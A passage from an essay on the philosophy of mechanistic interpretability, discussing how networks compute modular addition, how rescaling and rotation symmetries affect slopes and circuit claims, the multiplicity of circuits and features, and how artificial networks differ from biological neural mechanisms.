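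|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with output phase 2φ | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.20 | −0.08 | −0.30 | −0.29 | −0.07 |
| Score with output phase φ | −0.71 | −0.65 | −0.10 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.42 | −0.23 |

The first network correctly answers 1. The second answers 4, because it reads off the direction of the midpoint without doubling the angle. Both have the same units, activations and arrows from every unit to every answer, so a diagram without numbers can't explain why the first network answers correctly. Labeling the arrows "doubles the angle" would just state the numerical relation in words. The explanation doesn't need these particular phases, though, since any five evenly spaced phases would work about as well.

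He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubling in two-layer networks without attention. They trained a network with p = 23 and ReLU, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. The network still got every answer right with |x| or x², but its accuracy fell to about 4%, the level of chance, with x or x³.

This result fits the geometry, because midpoints in opposite directions must lead to the same answer. The network therefore needs a function that treats x and −x alike, at least in part. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 terms cancel when the units' phases are evenly spread. The swap is a stronger test than most ablations because the account predicts both which replacements will work and which will fail.

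He and colleagues also proved that the right answer scores highest in an idealised network that uses x², contains every frequency equally and has balanced phases. Here the factor for a − b is squared, and adding up the frequencies leaves small false peaks at 2a and 2b. For 1 + 4 with p = 7, the relative scores are 2.5 for 5, 0.75 for 1 and 2 (the remainders of 2b = 8 and 2a = 2), and −1 for every other answer. As the weights grow, the right answer's lead grows and its probability approaches 1.

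### One algorithm or two?

Zhong and colleagues concluded that networks can learn different algorithms from the same data. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the networks learn a single algorithm and differ in its details. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

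In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on that frequency's circle, and the network outputs the number that is in every group. For 1 + 4 with p = 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 4, 5 and 6, and frequency 2 gives them to 1, 2 and 5, so only 5 is in both groups. The Clock and Pizza formulas produce the same groups because the extra factor in the Pizza formula is never negative.

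McCracken and colleagues tested this on MLPs and both kinds of transformer, with one to four layers. They replaced each first-layer unit's input with the sum of a simple wave in *a* and a simple wave in *b*, and the networks stayed accurate across a wide range of training settings. Nanda and colleagues had fitted more complicated formulas that included products of waves. Both kinds of transformer also used few frequencies, and the number grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

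This is good evidence for a shared strategy, but the strategy leaves largely open how a network produces the waves. McCracken and colleagues accept this and compare the strategy to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a set of connected points that programmers can implement with different data structures. They allow that Clock and Pizza circuits might compute the same features very differently. On this view, Zhong and colleagues could be right about the circuits even if McCracken and colleagues are right about the algorithm.

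Several of the same researchers later made the stronger claim that the circuits themselves are not distinct, and that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice" (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, 2025). They downloaded one network of each kind that Zhong and colleagues had trained and examined the inputs to units that shared a frequency. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, which is what averaging would produce. Units in the supposed Clock network also responded most strongly when a and b were close together.

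They did find a clear exception in MLPs that receive the points for a and b side by side instead of added together. These networks need four dimensions, and their units' combined response hardly depends on a − b. This fits an earlier proof by Zhong and colleagues that any weighted sum of cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) that treats a and b alike contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). The factor is therefore a sign that a network adds the two points before doing anything else with them.

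But the data do not fully support the claim that the transformers are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two measures for many networks and found that neither always separates the two kinds of network. Yet their own statistics still show what they call a "very strong difference" between the groups in the similarity of slopes. They also found that some units in ordinary-attention networks carry a wave in a + b, and concluded that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity. A mixture, with more multiplication in some networks than in others, would fit both sets of results better than two separate algorithms or a single circuit.

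The question may also not have a yes-or-no answer. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other, and they argue that this depends on how abstractly one describes the computation. They tested a measure of equivalence on six hand-built methods for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four methods sorted the list and two counted its entries. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting, where 1 would mean that two methods were indistinguishable by this measure. So two methods can differ in detail and still be much more similar to each other than to a third.

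### Evidence for the algorithm, or the algorithm itself?

One view is that relations only constrain hypotheses, which would make the cosine formula for the scores evidence about an algorithm. The history of the research supports this view. The formula predicted scores well for almost two years before Yip and colleagues explained how ReLU units could produce them. They also explained why the scores of some Pizza networks look more like the Clock formula. These networks add waves at twice each main frequency, which help most where the Pizza factor is close to zero. Someone who relied on the total scores could therefore identify the wrong method.

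In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner also separate the relation from the algorithm. They say the algorithm represents numbers as rotations and combines the rotations, using sines and cosines to do so.

This separation is harder to maintain inside the network. The position of each number on a circle, the phase of each unit and the doubled phase of its output are all numerical relations, and together they specify every step from input to score. They are therefore the algorithm in mathematical form, whereas the formula for the scores is evidence for it. The relations also meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement, because each term corresponds to weights or activations in the network, and each dependence to a causal connection. Someone who knew all of them would have nothing left to learn about the algorithm except how a computer carries out the arithmetic.

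Zhong and colleagues come close to treating the output relation as the algorithm too. In an appendix, they define the Pizza algorithm by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| rather than by the circuit that computes it. This makes networks easy to classify, but a network that computed the same scores in some other way would also count as a Pizza.

For an interventionist like Woodward, the formulas can be explanatory whichever route produces them, and which formula one needs depends on the question. The shared term cos(w(a + b − c)) is enough to explain why a network answers 3 + 5 with 1 rather than 2. Only the extra factor explains why a single Pizza circle is more likely to fail on 1 + 4. Changing the sum from 1 + 4 to 3 + 4 would raise that factor from 0.22 to 0.90, while the Clock formula predicts no change in the right answer's score.

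The best example of a general law here is the relation between the modulus and the number of frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that if a network picks frequencies at random, the number it needs for the right answer to beat every wrong answer by a given margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, when the modulus is 113, four frequencies give at least an even chance that this margin is more than a tenth of the right answer's score. When the modulus is 113², or 12,769, eight are enough. A network needs so few because several unrelated waves rarely peak together at the same wrong answer, whatever circuit produces them.

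The theorem explains why a few frequencies are enough, but it doesn't explain why networks use so few. One-layer MLPs without a trained embedding use every available frequency. Adding a trained embedding or another layer sharply reduces the number, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

Similar relations appear in other tasks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on modular multiplication turns it into addition. With p = 7, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 7. For example, 3² leaves 2 and 3³ leaves 6, so the product of 2 and 6 has the same remainder as 3⁵, which is 5. The network therefore only has to add the exponents. Large models may also reuse addition circuits for different tasks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B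 uses the same 28 units in one layer for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August.

Explaining why these relations keep appearing requires looking at training. Nanda and colleagues found that the waves strengthened gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, before accuracy on new sums jumped. In a separate study, He and colleagues analysed how a unit comes to have a single frequency. Each unit starts with a random mixture of frequencies, all of which grow at first. A frequency's growth rate depends on the cosine of the gap between its output phase and twice its input phase, so a frequency with a gap of 60° starts out growing half as fast as an equally strong one with no gap. The frequency with the best combination of strength and phase soon dominates.

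This explains which frequency comes to dominate, but the analysis starts by dividing the weights into frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this assumes part of what needs explaining, since the fact that waves can represent modular addition doesn't show that training must find them. The paper instead tries to derive the dominant frequencies from statistics of the training data.

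## Whether slopes and circuits depend on arbitrary choices of description

Dividing a network's weights into frequencies is only one way to describe the network. Some choices of description change the slopes inside a network without changing any of its outputs. If a slope depends on such a choice, it is hard to see how it could explain what the network does.

### Rescaling a unit

Multiplying any ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, does not change the function the network computes. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) proves this from the fact that ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) when c is positive. The unit's activation becomes c times its original value, and dividing the outgoing weights by c cancels this change.

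In the toy network where A affects B through M, M = ReLU(1.5A) and B = 2M. With c = 10, these become M = ReLU(15A) and B = 0.2M. The table compares the two versions when A is 2.

| | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of M against A | 1.5 | 15 |
| M | 3 | 30 |
| Slope of B against M | 2 | 0.2 |
| Slope of B against A | 3 | 3 |
| B after setting M to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B after setting M to 3 | 6 | 0.6 |

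The slope from A to M can take any positive value but can't change sign, and M stays proportional to A while A is positive. The product of the slopes along the path is 3 in both versions. The input at which a unit switches on also stays the same, because the bias is scaled along with the weights, as the formal definition in *Path-conditioned training* (2026) requires. For example, ReLU(2p − q − 1) becomes ReLU(20p − 10q − 10), and if q is 1, both switch on when p passes 1. But a threshold on the unit's own activation, such as "M is above 3", changes.

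B = 3A still holds here only because A's scale was unchanged. If A is a hidden unit, someone could also multiply its activation by 10, and the relation would become B = 0.3A. Only a slope from the network's input to its output is independent of such choices of scale.

Comparisons between units are the most vulnerable to rescaling. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) points out that rescaling can put units with nonzero variance in any order of variance. Setting c to 10, for example, raises M's variance from 4 to 400. Multiplying the variance by the square of the outgoing weight removes the problem, since 4 × 2² and 400 × 0.2² are both 16. Attribution patching is safe for a similar reason, as it estimates the effect of removing M as 2 × (−3) = −6 before rescaling and 0.2 × (−30) = −6 after. In an attribution graph, rescaling a source feature doesn't change the numbers on its outgoing arrows,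 but rescaling a target feature multiplies every number on its incoming arrows.

Many quantities in science depend on the choice of scale. A gas expands 1.8 times as much per degree Celsius as per degree Fahrenheit, and either figure can help explain its expansion if we state the unit. Similarly, M's slope of 1.5 explains why M is 3 when A is 2. But thermometers can all use the same scale, while each hidden unit has its own, so M doesn't necessarily matter more than another unit just because its slope is five times as large.

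The scale does affect training, so the original and rescaled networks give the same answers only until someone trains them further. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that rescaling a unit affects how fast its incoming weights change relative to its outgoing ones. In a small step of gradient descent, each of M's two weights changes in proportion to the other. The slope of B against A therefore changes in proportion to 1.5² + 2² = 6.25 in the original network and to 15² + 0.2² = 225.04 in the rescaled one, about 36 times as much.

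### Other activation functions, gates and attention

Not every unit can be rescaled this way. According to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them, can be rescaled just like ReLU. Units that use tanh or a sine allow only a change of sign, and units that use GELU, Swish (also called SiLU) or the logistic function allow neither. For example, Swish(1) is 0.73 but Swish(10)/10 is 1.00, so if the incoming weights were multiplied by 10, dividing the outgoing weights by 10 would not restore the original output. The objection to slopes is therefore much weaker for a network of GELU units.

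In gated units, which compute Swish(g) × u, the scale of g is fixed but the scale of u is arbitrary, because multiplying u by c and dividing the outgoing weights by c changes nothing downstream. The factor c can be negative, since the activation is proportional to u. With a negative c, the activation of the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B, which is usually negative, would usually be positive, and its output weights would point away from "again" instead of towards it.

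Attention allows much more freedom in the choice of description. An attention module computes a short list of numbers called a query for the position it is updating, and a key for each position it might draw on. It scores each position by multiplying the query's numbers by the corresponding numbers in the key and adding the products. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, explain that one can transform the queries by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in the keys. Suppose the query is (6, 2) and the keys are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which gives scores of 8 and 4. Dividing the query's first number by 3 and multiplying the keys' first numbers by 3 gives a query of (2, 2) and keys of (3, 1) and (3, −1). The scores are still 8 and 4, but the cosine similarity between the keys has risen from 0 to 0.8.

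This matters for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that KeyDiff could discard different words in two versions of a model that compute the same function. Many models encode position by rotating queries and keys, which rules out some of the transformations that leave the function unchanged, but enough remain to change the cosines.

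Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, measured the practical effect of a simpler change, which multiplies a head's query weights by c and divides its key weights by c, or does the same to the weights that determine what the head passes on. Researchers sometimes rank attention heads by the size of their weights' gradients and remove the lowest-ranked. In the median of 66 tests, the original and rescaled versions of a layer shared only one of their top three heads. The worst result came from an ELECTRA model trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. Its two versions made identical predictions before any heads were removed, and their lists of 22 heads to remove differed in only four places. After the removals, one version was right 94.84% of the time and the other 50.92%, about chance.

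Kim chose these rescalings, and the public models in the study were naturally much closer to balance. But even mild rescaling changed the accuracy of one pruned model by 17.89 percentage points, and some model compression methods also rescale weights this way before anyone computes a gradient. Rankings based on removing each head and measuring the output agreed in all 66 tests. The results are about gradients with respect to weights, though Kim notes that gradients with respect to activations have the same problem whenever rescaling changes those activations.

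### Rotating a layer

We can also mix units instead of rescaling them one at a time. The direction in the earlier example puts weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on units with activations of 5 and 10, so its activation is 11. If we rotate the axes to make this direction the first coordinate, the same activations become 11 and 0.6 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = 2. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) shows that if the next layer takes weighted sums of these numbers, new weights can undo this or any other invertible change of basis. The rotation leaves the direction's activation at 11 but changes what the first coordinate measures.

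A ReLU prevents such rotations because it acts on each unit separately. If the units' inputs are 5 and −10, their activations are 5 and 0. In the rotated coordinates the inputs are −5 and −10, so a ReLU would set both to zero, and no later weights could recover the 5.

No such nonlinearity acts directly on the list h that passes between a transformer's blocks, but normalisation limits which changes of coordinates leave the model's computation the same. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that LayerNorm allows reordering the coordinates or flipping all their signs at once. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use, also allows flipping each sign separately. A full rotation requires first moving the normalisation step's scaling factors into the neighbouring weights. When Sweeney relabelled a model's coordinates and converted its steering directions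 to match, the directions' effects stayed the same to within 0.0001, but their lists of the ten largest coordinates no longer overlapped with the originals. A claim about "coordinate 17" therefore needs a fixed labelling, unlike a claim about a direction, which can be converted when the labels change.

Probes and steering directions need different conversions when the coordinates change. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 turns a steering direction of (1, 1) into (10, 1), but a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings. The probe's reading of the steering direction is 2 before and after the change, but the cosine similarity between them falls from 1 to about 0.2. Yao and colleagues therefore object to treating a probe and a steering direction as the same kind of object just because both are lists of the same length. Rotations and sign flips preserve the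 angle between a probe and a steering direction, so comparing the two in h is less risky than in the keys or queries.

Yao and colleagues propose as a general rule that if a quantity changes when a network is rewritten without changing its function, it describes how the network is written, not the model. They accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose slopes are facts about that network, but reply that anyone who wants to generalise must show that the slopes are stable across training runs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that definitions of interpretability based on such invariances don't make clear what goes wrong in practice when a method violates them. Kim's pruned models give one example of what can go wrong.

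The rule excludes fewer relations than it might seem to. In modular addition, rescaling a unit changes the height of its waves but not their frequency or phase, so the doubled phase is unaffected. For many networks, the arbitrary choices are also few and known. Zhao and colleagues report a proof that, except in a degenerate case, reordering and rescaling units are the only ways to rewrite a two-layer ReLU network without changing what it computes. Deeper networks can have others. For example, if a unit never switches on, making its bias more negative has no effect.

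### How many circuits fit one network

A similar objection applies to circuits, which have more alternative descriptions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual interpretability criteria identify a single explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

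They first ran every possible circuit on its own, with all other units and connections removed, and kept those that always gave the right answer. For each of these, they listed every way to interpret the units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with the units' activations. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. The other checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. For each algorithm, they looked for groups of units that could stand for its intermediate steps. A match counted only if copying those units' activations from one input to another always changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

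As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, though the reduction levelled off at about four gates.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two sets of units as two incompatible explanations. XOR also has only four cases, apart from some added noise, so a circuit for it can pass far more easily than one for modular addition. Testing a circuit in isolation also doesn't show what the parts outside it do.

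An example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how intervening on units can rule out circuits that give the right output. Two units, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A gives the right output, and so does one with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are the same size. But when X is 1, setting A to 0 leaves the real output at 1, while the circuit with only A would output 0. This rules out that circuit, and the same test on B rules out the other, so only the circuit with both units remains.

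The problem also appears in larger models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that can identify who receives something in a sentence while the rest of the model is switched off. By penalising overlap, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that share only 96 edges. Both circuits always ranked the right name above the wrong one.

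That doesn't show that GPT-2 uses both circuits. When Chen and colleagues removed the smaller circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the other circuit works only when most of the model is disabled, in which case it doesn't explain what the intact model does. Chen and colleagues also found a circuit with just three edges, and could still find good circuits after forbidding any one of the three, which counts against the first possibility.

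Circuits can also change with the wording of the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes evidence that different prompt templates for this task lead to systematically different circuits. These circuits could all describe the same computation, but that needs testing in each case. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own alternative circuits and found they were not functionally interchangeable.

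Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, left the rest of the model running. To answer "Scar" to one question, a model first had to work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. Yavuz chose 12 units and copied in their activations from a question whose answer is "Simba", which made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units, and did the same for other two-step questions. Sometimes two subsets with no units in common could each reverse the model's preference. This happened for 3 of the 10 questions where changing all 12 units reversed it in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

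### Features that split, and parts made of weights

Both slopes and circuits depend on a choice of which parts to describe. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions at a time from a large dictionary. Researchers choose the dictionary's size. In a larger dictionary, one feature often splits into several narrower ones, and Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled way to choose between the results.

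Splitting a feature changes slopes as well as diagrams. A small dictionary might have a "dog" feature where a larger one has "poodle" and "terrier". If "poodle" raises the score of the word "curly" with a slope of 3 and "terrier" with a slope of 1, the slope for "dog" over an equal mix of the two is 2, which is wrong for both breeds.

Even with a dictionary of fixed size, the same activations can be described using different features. If two units have activations of 3 and 4, a dictionary with one direction per unit needs two features to describe them. A dictionary that includes the direction (0.6, 0.8) needs only one, with an activation of 5. Both descriptions are exact, and which dictionary is sparser overall depends on the other inputs. Yao and colleagues say that preferring few active features reduces this ambiguity but generally doesn't eliminate it, so two training runs may find different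 features.

One response is to derive the parts from how the network computes. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) chose directions in each layer by their effect on the next layer. The method worked for modular addition and a small image classifier but did not make features in language models easier to interpret.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead splits each of the model's weight matrices into pieces that each read one direction in the activations and write another. The pieces should add up to the original weights, and each should be as simple as possible. The model should need as few of them as possible for any given input, and removing any combination of the others should leave the output unchanged.

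The last condition is meant to prevent splitting. Suppose the real weights contain a single "dog" piece of strength 1. One could split it into "poodle" and "terrier" pieces, each of strength 1, and add a correction of −1 to keep the total at 1. For a poodle, removing both the terrier piece and the correction leaves the correct strength of 1. But removing only the correction leaves 2, so the split violates the condition.

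Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It found about 10,000 active pieces, an average of 205 of which were needed at each position in a text. They report less splitting than with transcoders. But keeping only the needed pieces raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about 8–12% of its training. A short search for harmful combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces changed the model's predictions moderately, and a longer search largely destroyed them. The method makes the choice of pieces less arbitrary, but the researchers still had to decide how much weight to give each requirement, and they aren't confident that their measure of simplicity is the best one.

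### Does there have to be one right decomposition?

Williams and colleagues question the assumption that a network has one correct decomposition. In biology, a neuron's firing can be a single step in one mechanism and the result of another, the opening and closing of ion channels. Researchers choose between these levels according to what they want to know, and neither is the true one. Williams and colleagues recommend judging decompositions of a network in the same way, by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The dependence on abstraction that Sun and Toneva describe also means that a circuit always has more than one interpretation.

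This is a good reply to the worry about splitting, and it helps relations and diagrams equally. A slope for "dog" and a slope for "poodle" can both be correct, just as a coarse diagram and a detailed one can. The reply is weaker against Méloux and colleagues, who kept both the question and the kind of simplification fixed so that differences of purpose could not explain the disagreement. They allow that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict and control a network. But if two circuits predict different results for the same intervention on the same network, at least one is wrong, whatever the researcher's purpose.

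Rescaled slopes don't need the pluralist reply, because slopes of 1.5 and 15 are the same fact in different units, and anyone who knows the scaling factor c can convert one into the other. No such conversion exists between Chen and colleagues' two circuits.

A relation can also cover many circuits at once. In Yavuz's experiments, the sum of single units' effects accounted for 84–90% of the variation in effect between subsets of units, depending on the model, though the subsets' effects were on average about a fifth smaller than the sum. If a model prefers "Scar" by 4 points and changing any one of 12 units lowers this lead by exactly 1, any five units are enough to reverse the preference, and there are 792 ways to choose five. A diagram of one set would leave out 791 equally good ones, but the rule that the effects add up covers them all and explains why there are so many. The rule is still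 about units, so a researcher who divided the model into directions or pieces of weights would have to measure the effects again.

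## How artificial networks differ from biological mechanisms

Yavuz could try all 4,096 subsets of 12 units because changing a unit in a language model takes little compute and gives the same result every time. Nobody can do that with 12 neurons in a living brain. Most arguments about whether quantitative relations explain what a system does come from research on nerves and cells, so some may depend on difficulties that artificial networks don't have.

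### Reading the weights

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah lists reasons why artificial networks are easier to study than brains. For example, a researcher can record the response of every unit to any number of inputs, whereas neuroscientists can record from only a limited number of neurons. Kästner and Crook add that researchers know a network's architecture, its training data and every weight, and can perform any experiment on it with complete precision. Researchers can also design networks to be easier to study, for example by keeping calculations linear where this does little harm to performance. These advantages require access to the weights, which most users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have.

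Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate the slope of one activation against another instead of measuring it. By the chain rule, they multiply the slopes along each path between the two activations, then add up the results. Suppose A feeds into B directly with weight 3, and also feeds into M = ReLU(1.5A), which feeds into B with weight −2. For positive A, the slope of B against A is 3 + 1.5 × (−2) = 0. A plot would be flat, and setting A to a different positive value would leave B unchanged, so an experimenter might conclude that nothing connects them. The weights show that two paths connect them and cancel out, which a researcher studying a brain would have to block one of the paths to discover.

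Hodgkin and Huxley used the steepness of the sodium conductance to estimate charges they couldn't see. An artificial network's weights are already stored in a file, so we don't need a relation such as B = 3A to infer them. If quantitative relations only constrain hypotheses about mechanisms, then in an artificial network those hypotheses have to be about something other than the wiring, such as the method that the weights carry out.

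Some generalisations that biologists would have to test are true of a network by design. InceptionV1 applies the same weights across the whole image, so a curve detector in one place has exactly the same slopes as its copies elsewhere. Kästner and Crook point out that each neuron in a brain has to learn its own weights, even if many neurons learn to detect the same thing.

### Recorded neurons and fitted weights

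Neuroscientists often have to infer how neurons affect one another from recordings of their activity. Scientific Frontline's *Behold the neuron, a complicated cell with a simple mission* (2026) describes a study of this kind by the physicist Christopher Lynn, who asked how much of a neuron's activity depends on each of its inputs separately. Lynn divided recordings into short windows of time and counted each neuron as active (1) or silent (0) in each window. The model gives the probability that a neuron is active as an S-shaped function of

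b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x's are the activities of the input neurons, and b and the w's are fitted constants. It matches how the neuron's activity depends on each input alone and assumes nothing further about combinations of inputs. This makes it an artificial neuron with two possible outputs, much like the one that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943.

The study separates three sources of variability: direct dependencies, which the model can capture; higher-order dependencies, which involve combinations of inputs; and latent variability, which comes from anything outside the recorded inputs. If a neuron is active whenever at least one of two inputs is active, direct dependencies predict its activity perfectly. If it instead computes the XOR of the two inputs, and each input is active half the time, direct dependencies predict nothing, because the neuron is active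 half the time whether or not a given input is active.

Direct dependencies accounted for most of the variability, although Lynn had expected the three sources to contribute about equally. The fitted weights also reproduced known features of the connections between neurons. These results suggest that real neurons behave more like the units of an artificial network than one would expect from their biology, which makes it more plausible that arguments about one apply to the other.

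However, "explaining" variability statistically only means predicting it. Suppose an unrecorded neuron Z is active half the time, and X and Y each independently match it 90% of the time. X and Y then match each other 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A model fitted to predict Y from X would give X a weight of about 3, even though stimulating X would not affect Y. Adding recordings of Z to the model would reduce the weight on X to zero. This is a noisy version of the toy network in which A and B both depend on x. Fitted weights can therefore agree with the anatomy in many cases and still be wrong about a particular pair of neurons.

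Prediction errors can also have different causes in brains and artificial networks. When a formula fails to predict some of a brain's activity, the error may come from neurons that nobody recorded or from random events inside cells. A trained network with no randomness has neither problem, so any error comes from the formula itself. For example, the cosine formula for modular addition leaves 5% of the variation in the network's scores unexplained, but the errors are the same on every run, and researchers could list them for every input.

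Stimulating neurons gives better evidence about causes than only recording them. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in a worm's head one at a time while recording activity across its brain. They measured the direction, strength and timing of signals in 23,433 pairs of neurons, and whether each signal excited or inhibited its target. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* lists 188 neurons in the atlas, so the experiment covered about two-thirds of the 188 × 187 possible pairs.

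Anatomists had already mapped the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, but signals did not travel as models based on the anatomy predicted. Experiments with mutant worms showed that part of the difference came from chemical signals that travel outside the synapses, the junctions drawn in the wiring diagram. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* explains that researchers may need stimulation to find out whether even a mapped synapse excites or inhibits.

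The worm is a real example of a circuit diagram that needs both numbers and extra arrows. In an artificial network, the table of weights gives the sign and size of every connection, and signals can travel only through those connections. A missing path in the full network therefore proves that one unit doesn't affect another, while in a worm it is only good evidence.

Researchers can also train an artificial network to predict a neuron's responses without trying to match its wiring. Chirimuuta contrasts the hope that machine learning will find deep patterns in large sets of brain recordings with the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac's complaint that "wishful thinking has replaced the conceptual drive behind experiments". Kästner and Crook respond to Chirimuuta's concern that such networks predict well but don't provide scientific understanding. They say the concern usually arises because nobody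 understands the networks' learned structure, which mechanistic interpretability could change. That would explain the artificial network, but it would explain the neuron only if the two worked in the same way, which good predictions alone can't establish.

### No undiscovered channels

Hodgkin and Huxley's equations described the nerve impulse without identifying the physical mechanism behind it, which turned out to be ion channels. An artificial network's equations leave no gap of this kind, because they fully specify the network.

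Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare an interpretability researcher to a physicist who knows every particle and force in the universe and can move each atom at will. They call interpretability a "strange science" because its researchers already have the equations and run experiments to understand them, whereas other scientists look for equations that describe what they observe.

For any artificial network, we can give a complete account of the causes of an output by tracing every step the network takes from the input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this trace the straightforward explanation. It is even a formal proof that the input gives that output, but they say it is usually not a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

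The five-unit network that adds numbers modulo 7 shows why. Its trace for 3 + 5 lists activations of 0, 0.08, 0.61, 0.30 and 0, then 35 multiplications that give the answer 1 the highest score. For 1 + 4, the activations are 0, 0, 0.01, 0.21 and 0.12, and the answer is 5. Every step is correct, but neither trace shows that the network doubles an angle, which is what the two calculations have in common. A large model's trace would also be too long to read. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, so processing one word takes roughly 175 billion multiplications, which would take about 5,500 years to read at one a second.

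The trace has no gaps, which is a problem for the view that an explanation improves as it fills more gaps. It also gives the right activations at every layer, so it fully meets Ayonrinde and Jaburi's (2025) standard of faithfulness. They therefore need a second standard, which their paper *Evaluating Explanations* takes from several traditions in the philosophy of science. By this standard, a good explanation is mechanistic, testable, simple, hard to alter without making it worse, and successful on data that nobody had when it was proposed.

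Quantitative relations do well by these criteria. The cosine formula captures nearly all the variation in the modular addition network's scores with ten fitted numbers (a frequency and a strength for each of five waves). Ayonrinde and Jaburi also count appealing to general laws about neural networks as a virtue in an explanation, though they don't accept laws alone as mechanistic explanations. So on their view, a relation can help make one mechanistic explanation better than another.

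Researchers don't know how training has organised a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this gap using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for analysing any system that processes information: the goal of the computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. Researchers know almost everything about a network's implementation but often don't know its algorithm. With the nerve, they had equations but didn't know the smaller parts underlying them, whereas with a network they don't know the higher-level organisation of the parts its equations describe. A label such as "detects danger" is still a filler, but it should be replaced by an account of how known weights work together, which discovering smaller parts could not supply.

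Researchers with complete access to a network can still disagree about that organisation. *Evaluating Explanations* describes two groups who studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that both appeared valid but contradicted each other. Simon and colleagues note that the field doesn't yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description, so researchers may also disagree about what they are looking for.

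Better instruments helped to settle what was in the nerve's membrane, but they won't reveal the features in an artificial network, because researchers can already see every number in it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely instead on a version of the "no miracles" argument, which philosophers use to defend belief in unobservable things such as electrons. They argue that if an explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and the activations pass causal tests, it would be an astonishing coincidence for the explanation to be badly wrong. The argument is reasonable for modular addition, where researchers can test every input, but weaker where several circuits pass the same tests, because at most one of them can be the right account of the network.

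### Order without duration

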